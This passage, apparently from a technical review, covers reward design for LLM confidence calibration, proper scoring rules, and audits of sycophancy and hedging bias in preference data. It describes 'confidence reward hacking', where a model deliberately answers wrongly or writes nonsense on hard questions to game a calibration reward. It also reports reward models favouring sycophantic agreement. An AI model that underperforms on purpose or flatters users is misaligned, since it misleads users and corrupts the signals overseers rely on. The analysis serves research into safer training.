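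Developers also use this score in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models and deciding which to release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

The published version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%, getting 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made more than three times as many errors.

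### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors that depends on a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it.

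At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, an error that the 2026 version corrects.) If a model's confidence is 60%, the expected reward for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected reward is +0.6. At t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 and the expected reward at 60% confidence rises to 0.2, so the model should answer. Setting t to 0 gives the plain correctness reward.

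With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 per SimpleQA question and o4-mini −0.56, which reverses their ranking. With a penalty of 3, the averages would be −0.46 and −2.10, and both models would have scored higher by never answering.

An equivalent version gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. These are the original scores multiplied by 1 − t and then increased by t, so the best decision is the same. Some people find this version easier to grasp. If "I don't know" scores 0.75 points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

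Examiners have long used penalties like these, as in older versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the question. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does, and making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily scores best when the penalty is low but loses to a more cautious model when it is high. If the question states the threshold, the same model can score best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right is above the stated figure.

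Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They tried it on four leading models from early 2026 or earlier (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). With no stated penalty, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four; Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised all four scores. But stating the rules did not fix the models' judgement. They abstained more as the threshold rose, yet all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the safeguard.

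Kalai and colleagues designed the scheme for evaluation, but a developer can use the same numbers as a training reward. Its weakness as a training signal is that it reflects only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. At t = 0.75, correct answers given with 76% and 99% confidence both receive a reward of 1. To reward the stated confidence itself, a developer needs a scoring rule.

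### Why the Brier score is proper

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right and c the confidence it states. Any particular answer is simply right or wrong, so p stands for the model's success rate over questions that it can't tell apart. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Both sides expand to p − 2pc + c². The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on what the model states, and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p. The model therefore does best only by stating its honest confidence, which makes the rule strictly proper.

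The formula also gives the penalty for misreporting confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right that claims 95% adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to its expected loss. Claiming 65% adds only 0.0025. Training on the Brier score therefore discourages gross overconfidence strongly but errors of a few percentage points only weakly.

Squaring the gap is essential. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome. Its expected value would be

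p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c

For a given p, the average penalty is a straight line in c, so it is lowest at one end. The model does best by claiming 100% when p is above one half and 0% when p is below. At p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.48 for honestly reporting 60%. Although this score records margins, it rewards the same rounding as the single-outcome contest.

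In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a recent method by Ma and colleagues uses the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, which is not a proper score. The harm may be small if the smoothing is heavy. Absolute error is lowest when confidence equals the median of its target, and the average of many attempts at a question stays close to p, the probability of a correct answer, so the median does too. The result of a single attempt is always 0 or 1, so using it as the target would push confidence to one of those extremes.

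### What proper rules have in common

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Such a rule gives a reward of f(c) for reporting confidence c when the answer is right, and g(c) when it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c). For a fixed c, this is a straight line as p varies, so each possible report corresponds to one line. A rule is proper if, at every p, no line is higher than the one for the report c = p. The expected reward for honesty is therefore the maximum of these lines at each p, which makes it a convex (upward-bending) function of p. Each report's line touches this curve at p = c, where the report is honest.

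Leonard Savage developed this account in a 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery extended it in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). It also works in reverse. Take any smooth convex curve G(p), and its tangent lines give a proper rule:

f(c) = G(c) + (1 − c)·G′(c)

g(c) = G(c) − c·G′(c)

With G(p) = −p(1 − p), these formulas give the rewards −(1 − c)² and −c², which are the Brier score with its sign reversed. With G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), they give the log score, whose rewards are log c and log(1 − c).

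The more sharply the curve bends at p, the more a small misreport there lowers the expected score. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the log curve bends far more near 0 and 1, so the log score penalizes misreports about rare events much more heavily. Stating 0.1% for something that has a 1% chance lowers the average score by about 0.014 under the log score and 0.00008 under the Brier score.

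Convexity also rewards the model for stating higher confidence in answers that are more likely to be correct. In the earlier example of ten questions, stating 80% and 40% earned a better Brier score than stating 60% for every question, and any strictly proper scoring rule would rank them the same way.

A fixed bonus for right answers adds a multiple of p to the curve. This changes the curve's slope but not its curvature, so honest confidence remains the best report. The slope determines whether the model gains by being right.

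### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

The Brier score alone does not consistently reward a model for being correct. When a model honestly reports its confidence p, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and negative in between. In the Nobel example, answering 1969 with 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24. Answering 1492 with 0% confidence earns a higher reward, 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated. In practice, models that Tan and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone ended up giving almost no correct answers.

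Damani and colleagues avoid this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

and if the model states some other confidence c, it is p² − (c − p)².

In the Nobel example, saying 1969 with 60% confidence earns 0.84 if right and −0.36 if wrong, an average of 0.36. Saying 1969 with certainty averages 0.20. Saying 1968 with an honest 40% averages 0.16, and the deliberate error with 0% confidence still earns 0. The RLCR theorem shows that the best policy is to give the most likely answer and state its real chance of being right. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that chance, and among answers with honest confidence, it is highest for the most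 likely one.

The proof covers other scoring rules as well. Let λ be the bonus for a right answer and S(c, 1) and S(c, 0) the losses for stating c when the answer is right and wrong. The honest expected reward is

W(p) = λp − p·S(p, 1) − (1 − p)·S(p, 0)

Suppose p rises slightly. The honest report rises too, but since that report was already the best available, a tiny change in it has no first-order effect on the expected reward. What remains is the direct effect of being right more often:

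W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

A better answer therefore never earns less than a worse one if and only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which has a maximum of 1 at p = 0, so λ = 1 is the smallest bonus that works.

Under RLCR, the expected reward p² always rises with the chance of a right answer, but it is nearly flat near zero, so the model has little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. The theorem does not cover this side effect. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. The plain correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases. RLCR therefore shifts the incentive toward questions that the model can already mostly answer.

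RLCR also doesn't teach a model to abstain. If the checker counts "I don't know" as wrong, that answer earns at most 0, while a guess with honestly stated confidence earns more on average if it has any chance of being right. The model learns to guess and report low confidence, which leaves the user or the surrounding software to decide what to do with the guess.

### Where the log score fails

The log score is as proper as the Brier score, and pretraining already uses it to score next-token predictions, so it might seem the natural choice for the calibration term. With a bonus of 1 for right answers, the honest expected reward is

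p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0.1% confidence scores log 0.999, or −0.001. The model therefore scores higher with a deliberately wrong answer than with one that has an even chance of being right. Tan and colleagues put the break-even point at about 65%, so even the Nobel model, with its 60% chance of being right, would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

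For the log score, the difference S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A larger bonus shrinks the range of p in which this is a problem, but no finite bonus removes it.

In practice, a developer can remove this problem by limiting the confidence that the model is allowed to state. Tan and colleagues multiply the log score by 1/log 202, about 0.19, and keep the bonus at 1. The expected reward then rises with p whenever p is above 1/203, and the lowest confidence their models could express was 1/202. The objection to the log score therefore applies to versions with unlimited penalties and does not apply to a scaled-down, capped version.

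### Which reward pairs are safe

Tan and colleagues call this kind of deliberate failure confidence reward hacking. A model can also fail deliberately on only some questions. If its best effort is right 60% of the time, it can make a real attempt on half of the questions and write nonsense on the rest, then honestly state a success rate of 30%. By changing the share of nonsense, it can reach any success rate between 0 and 60%. The reward is therefore safe only if the honest expected reward never falls as p rises. If it falls anywhere, some models will gain by getting more answers wrong.

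Damani and colleagues consider a fixed bonus plus a scoring rule. Tan and colleagues allow any smooth pair of rewards f(c) and g(c), so the bonus for being right can itself depend on the stated confidence. They prove that a pair is safe if and only if it meets three conditions, which in slightly rearranged notation are:

1. There is a function ω(c) such that f′(c) = (1 − c)·ω(c) and g′(c) = −c·ω(c).
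2. ω(c) is never negative.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The first two make the pair proper. For a given p, the slope of the expected reward in c is p·f′(c) + (1 − p)·g′(c), which equals (p − c)·ω(c). If ω is strictly positive, raising the stated confidence increases the expected reward when c is below p and decreases it when c is above p, so reporting p is the only best choice. If ω is zero, as with the plain correctness reward, reporting p is one of many equally good choices.

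The third condition is that, at the lowest confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. This removes the reason to fail on purpose. The honest expected reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Under the first two conditions, f never falls and g never rises, so this gap is smallest near zero confidence, and a developer only needs to check it there.

The last two columns below give the Nobel model's expected reward for stating each year with honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0 in every row.

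| Reward | If right | If wrong | Safe? | 1969 at 60% | 1968 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | Yes, but ignores confidence | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Brier only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | No | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | Yes | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | No | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Correctness and log score | 1 + log c | log(1 − c) | No | −0.07 | −0.27 |
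| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + log(1 − c) | Yes | 0.23 | 0.09 |

With the reward in the fourth row, developers who raise the Brier term's weight to improve calibration can reward deliberate wrong answers. If the weight is k, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the third condition fails when k exceeds 1. The expected reward for honesty is p − kp(1 − p), which is negative when p is below (k − 1)/k. With k = 2, the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence whenever its chance of being right is below one half.

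This kind of sabotage can be hard to notice because the model gives up only on hard questions, and Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may even rise during training while it happens. Weights below 1 are safe, but they reduce the penalty for misreporting in proportion to k. A weight of 1 gives the strongest calibration incentive that a Brier term can safely provide when the bonus is 1.

A developer might exceed the limit on purpose. If the checker counts abstentions as wrong, setting k to 1/(1 − t) makes abstaining the better option whenever p is below t, as in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. For t = 0.75 the weight is 4, and a 60% answer has an expected reward of −0.36. Tan and colleagues suggest that rewards which favor abstention at low confidence may be the responsible choice where speculation would spread falsehoods. However, this reward gives "I don't know" and a nonsense answer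 the same score if both are given with 0% confidence. A scheme that scores abstention as a separate response can avoid rewarding nonsense.

The safe rewards also differ in how they penalize overstated and understated confidence, which matters because models don't always know their exact chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating either 80% or 40% lowers the expected reward under RLCR by 0.04 compared with stating 60%. Under the Brier-log hybrid, which Tan and colleagues adopt from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, stating 80% lowers it by 0.077 and stating 40% by 0.038. A model trained with the hybrid should therefore err on the low side when it is unsure of its own reliability. Tan and colleagues also construct safe rewards that penalize understatement more, so a developer can choose which error to discourage more.

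Rounding does little harm under any of these rules. If the model can state only whole percentages, its best report is one of the two values on either side of its true chance of being correct.

### From thresholds to a scoring rule

RLCR is a weighted average of the abstention scheme over all thresholds. Suppose a model states a confidence of 60%. We can read this as a decision at every threshold, with the model answering at thresholds below 60% and abstaining at those above. We then score each decision under the abstention scheme and take the weighted average.

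Give threshold t the weight 2(1 − t). If the answer is right, each threshold below c contributes 1 times its weight and the others contribute nothing. The total is

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

If the answer is wrong, each threshold below c contributes −t/(1 − t) times its weight, and the factor 1 − t cancels:

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. At a confidence of 60% they give 0.84 and −0.36, as before.

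The derivation explains why the model does best to report its confidence honestly. At each threshold t, the best choice is to answer if p is above t and abstain if p is below it. Only a stated confidence of c = p leads to the right choice at every threshold.

The weights reflect an assumption about how cautious users are. The factor 1 − t comes from the choice of scale and disappears if a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. On that scale, RLCR weights every threshold equally, as if users were spread evenly from those who will accept any guess to those who want near-certainty. The Brier-log hybrid weights all thresholds equally on the original scale, where errors at high thresholds carry very large penalties. This gives more weight to cautious users, so the hybrid penalizes overconfidence more than RLCR does.

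Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward pair is a weighted average of abstention schemes, plus a fixed reward for a right answer and an equal or smaller one for a wrong answer. Choosing among safe rewards therefore means deciding which thresholds matter most, and the developer of a medical assistant might well choose differently from the developer of a quiz game.

### What the proofs assume

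In all of these results, p is the chance that the checker marks the answer right. If the checker makes mistakes, this can differ from the chance that the answer is true. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time then passes 72% of the time, so it earns the highest expected reward by reporting 72% confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Training against such a judge would reward length as well as correctness and teach the model to be confident in long answers.

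Errors in the answer key cause similar problems. If the key listed 1968 as the first year of the economics prize, RLCR would train the model to answer 1968 with high confidence, much as misinformed raters would. A proper scoring rule improves the format of the label but doesn't make its source more reliable.

A checker must also be able to mark the event as simply right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit and answers with several possible correct forms to future work. The proofs also don't guarantee that training will reach the optimum they describe. They show that the reward gives the model no reason to be dishonest or fail on purpose, but not that the model will be calibrated.

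Finally, a scoring rule can't supply facts that the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues analyze arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where nothing else in the data helps predict the answer. They prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Further training with a proper scoring rule can still teach the model to say that its guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

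Kalai and colleagues reject calibration error as a measure of hallucination because a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Some users will ignore the number and believe the answer. Under RLCR, the birthday guess gets slightly more reward than abstaining, by about 0.0000075. Whoever deploys the model still has to choose the confidence below which users are better off seeing no answer.

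## Audits of preference data and reward models

Pairwise comparisons favor true and candid answers only if the judges do, and a developer can check the judges' choices before training a language model on them. One method is to look through existing human labels for what the winning replies have in common. This shows what raters reward, but the two replies in a real pair usually differ in many ways at once. A developer can instead isolate one difference, such as a hedge, by writing two replies that are otherwise identical and seeing which one a reward model scores higher. However, these replies may look unlike those that a model produces in training.

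### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers pick the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

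Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won, though not always the best. Truthful replies were also more likely to win. Each feature had a small effect, changing the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points with the other features equal. The regression controls for those other features only statistically, and it relies on GPT-4's labels for them. The agreement feature also covers harmless cases, such as a reply that respects a user's taste in poetry.

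Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions. In each prompt a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the user's mistake. They gave the sycophantic reply an advantage by sampling 4,096 versions and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

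The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, five per pair, also chose between the sycophantic reply and the explained correction without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistake, so their errors seem to reflect a failure to spot the falsehood more than a preference for flattery.

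### When the user is right

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so an audit should record whether each user was right. In a study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this for the datasets HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study how people's values differ, annotators from five countries choose among four replies.

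The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 examples: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. They split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs, which gave 32,891 comparisons.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then graded every example. It classified each claim as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable, with separate labels for partly valid claims and for matters of faith or values. It then rated how much each reply agreed with the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for an explicit endorsement. For example, if a user says that the first Nobel Memorial Prize in economics dates from 1968, a firm correction scores 0 and "exactly right" scores 6. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers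 on 275 of the 299 replies checked.

The main measure is the agreeability gap, which is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive gap means raters tended to choose the reply that endorsed more of what the user said.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
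| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Agreeability gap, all claims** | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap on contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, so many of the labels carry no information about agreement. Where the replies differed in agreeability, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference concerns valid claims, which a good assistant should endorse. On invalid moral claims, the three groups of raters did not all lean the same way. The table therefore does not show a simple preference for flattery, which would make the gap large everywhere and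 largest where the user was wrong.

A second measure counts only replies that agreed with a claim they should have corrected or qualified. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the preferred reply had this fault, and in 8.8% only the rejected reply did. The difference was about 2 percentage points in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers also counted the opposite fault, strongly challenging a valid claim. In 6.3% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the rejected reply had this fault, and in 2.2% only the preferred reply did. In all three datasets, this difference was larger than the one for inappropriate agreement. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a dislike of replies that contradict users who are right, and training on that dislike should make a model more accurate.

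The audit still shows a problem in some parts of the data. On invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap of 23.4% means the more agreeable reply won at least 62% of the pairs that differed. If ties were as common there as in Chatbot Arena overall, it won about 74%. The amplification theorems show how heavy training can turn a majority of that size into almost universal agreement. The gap also varied with the user's manner. On unverifiable claims in Chatbot Arena, it was +5.3% when users seemed open to disagreement and +17.2% when they seemed hostile to it. On invalid claims from open users, it was −3.5%, so voters leaned towards the more critical reply.

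Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their raters have different roles. Someone voting on a public ranking site may choose whatever they personally like, while an annotator in a study of values may think harder about what a good reply would be. If so, a developer could reduce the bias by changing the instructions or the pool of raters. But the bias also appears in Community Alignment, where the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1% among US annotators, although this figure is based on only 375 pairs from about 125 conversations.

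These comparisons hold the type of claim fixed but not the replies. In Chatbot Arena the two replies usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be clearer or better informed. The gaps therefore show which replies raters chose, but not whether agreement was the reason or what a reward model would learn from the labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels can favor agreement for good reasons, and a model trained on them can still learn a general link between agreement and reward. They recommend checking each type of claim separately and reweighting the data before training.

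### The penalty for hedging

Preference training can discourage a model from reporting uncertainty if raters penalize doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public comparison datasets, including HH-RLHF, for expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure, maybe" and expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters showed no liking for it. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts expressing doubt 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones expressing certainty.

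A preference for plain statements can still reward overconfidence, because readers take plain statements as confident. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, together with the opening words of an AI system's reply. The participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic openings, but relied on answers with doubtful openings only about 10% of the time.

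The dataset counts don't control for answer quality. Writers hedge more when they know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were wrong. To remove the effect of answer quality, Zhou and colleagues gave a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with replies that contained only an opening phrase and no answer. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful phrases predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The human labels were much less lopsided. Replies without answers are odd inputs for a reward model, though, so this test may exaggerate the penalty for real replies.

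*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) later used complete answers to test five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a public leaderboard. It compared direct answers with hedged ones. For the Nobel question, these would be "The answer is 1969" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1969". Both versions give the same answer to the same question, so any difference in score comes from the hedge. A reward model should score the direct correct answer highest, then the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer.

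None of the five reward models followed this order reliably. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one. When the researchers hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with a range from 9.4 to 30.6. The old OpenAssistant model had the smallest drop, but its accuracy was already low and had less room to fall. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the leaderboard's top model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

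The reward models also penalized hedges on wrong answers, where a hedge is most useful. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the top model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly in 2.4% of cases. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for dropping hedges, whether its answers are right or wrong. However, one reward model from the Allen Institute for AI usually scored hedged wrong answers higher on a set of plausible trivia questions.

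Fein and colleagues could largely remove the penalty without retraining. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, or activations, and calculates the score from them. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new reply:

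h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, h′ has no component along p, so the score cannot depend on that component. The average accuracy drop across the test sets shrank to less than 2 points for three of the reward models, and the other two became slightly more accurate with the hedge than without it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

After the correction, each of the five reward models usually scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer above the hedged version if it had ranked that answer above the wrong one, and below the hedged version if it had not. The scores thus contained some information about which questions were hard for the models, which their bias against hedges had mostly hidden before the correction. The pattern was less clear in mathematics.

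The researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and noted which label gave the highest score. They then checked whether the reward model preferred higher labels on questions it had answered correctly. The rank correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. Removing the corresponding directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the top model. Removing half as much left the top model's correlation almost unchanged. Developers who use this method therefore have to tune it for each reward model.

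Replacing human raters with a language model, as *Tulu 3* did, doesn't guarantee more tolerance for expressions of uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after hedges were added to its answers with the content unchanged. In Bradley-Terry terms, the hedges lowered GPT-4o's score by about 1.6 points relative to GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than four times its original lead of 0.35. All three models are now old, and a newer judge with better instructions might be fairer.

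### Measuring the reward for agreement

The method that worked for hedges failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The reward models then scored the suggested answer highest on 24% to 63% of questions when it was wrong, and on 60% to nearly 100% when it was right. For the Allen Institute's model, the figures were 58% and 99.6%.

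Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other damage. The Meta audit suggests this is because raters often rightly reward agreement with valid claims, so a reward model can predict many labels correctly by favoring agreement. To be less sycophantic, the model has to distinguish users' correct claims from their incorrect ones, and subtracting a fixed direction can't add that ability. Hedges are easier to discount because their wording is much the same whether the answer is true or false.

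Reward tilt measures this incentive for each prompt. It is the average score of replies that agree with the user minus the average score of replies that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues estimated it on general-knowledge questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and tentatively guesses that it does. In other prompts, the model has already answered and the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

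For each prompt, the researchers had the same language model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones. They changed only its instructions, telling it either to support the user's view or to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored all 128 replies.

The tilt was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. A positive tilt was slightly more common when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one. The share was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model was no safer within this range of sizes. These reward models favored the truth on most prompts, as the defence of comparisons would predict, but they still favored agreeing with a user's misconception on about one question in three.

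Shapira and colleagues warn that their two sets of replies differ in more than whether they agree with the user. The instructions for the agreeing replies forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so those replies probably sound more assured and encouraging. Since reward models give hedged replies lower scores, assurance may account for part of the measured tilt toward agreement. The measurement could also understate the tilt if the corrections contain more explanation and the reward models score explanations highly. The researchers did not control for length or tone. A few prompts have no right answer, such as one in which the user asks the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

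They then tested whether the tilt predicts behavior. They split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model, using the same reward model to choose among its replies. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one.

The result could have come out differently, because a few exceptionally high-scoring corrections can reverse the effect of a positive average, and because the replies came from a model that was not used to measure the tilt. The test shows that a developer can measure the tilt on one model's replies and use it to predict which way selection will push another model across a group of prompts.

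### From an audit to a trained model

Much of this evidence depends on language models as graders, and they often disagree about individual pairs of replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their audit with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models and the original grader found a positive overall gap in every dataset, between 7% and 11% in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and between 1.5% and 3.4% in Community Alignment. But two graders gave the same verdict on which reply in a pair was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, only 54% to 61% of the time.

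Random grading errors would shrink the measured gaps between preferred and rejected replies, so the true gaps may be larger. Errors that all the graders share are more worrying, because averaging doesn't remove them. If every grader believed a popular misconception, each would count agreement with it as appropriate, and the audit would miss the problem.

Even an accurate audit would not show how much of the bias survives training. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to suit a belief the user had stated, and repeating a user's mistake, such as discussing a poem under the wrong poet's name. Both became less common when they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, even though the same reward model sometimes scored sycophantic replies above corrections. Both fell further when they added a request for truthful replies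 to the start of each conversation before scoring it, so the ordinary scores were still making the chosen replies less truthful than they could have been.

By contrast, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as its own reinforcement learning progressed. The reward model was the same, but the starting model, prompts and optimization method differed. The model was also sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining or learning to imitate example answers probably contributed.

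Shapira and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared a public language model with a version trained further by PPO. The trained version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts, although their reward models had shown a negative tilt on most of them. The reward used in that training may have been more biased than the ones they measured. Agreement may also have risen steeply on a minority of prompts and fallen only slightly on the rest, if the starting model seldom agreed with the user on those.

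## Experiments that train on preferences

Training runs show how much of a reward model's bias reaches the language model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first compared the stated confidence of two pairs of public models. One model in each pair had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The other had also been trained on preferences, using PPO for a version of Llama 3 8B and DPO for Tulu 2 7B. All four answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained models rated most answers near the top of the scale.

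The researchers then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took preferred and rejected replies from a standard benchmark and attached a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the same reply higher when it had a high confidence rating than when it had a low one, even if raters had rejected the reply.

### What PPO did to stated confidence

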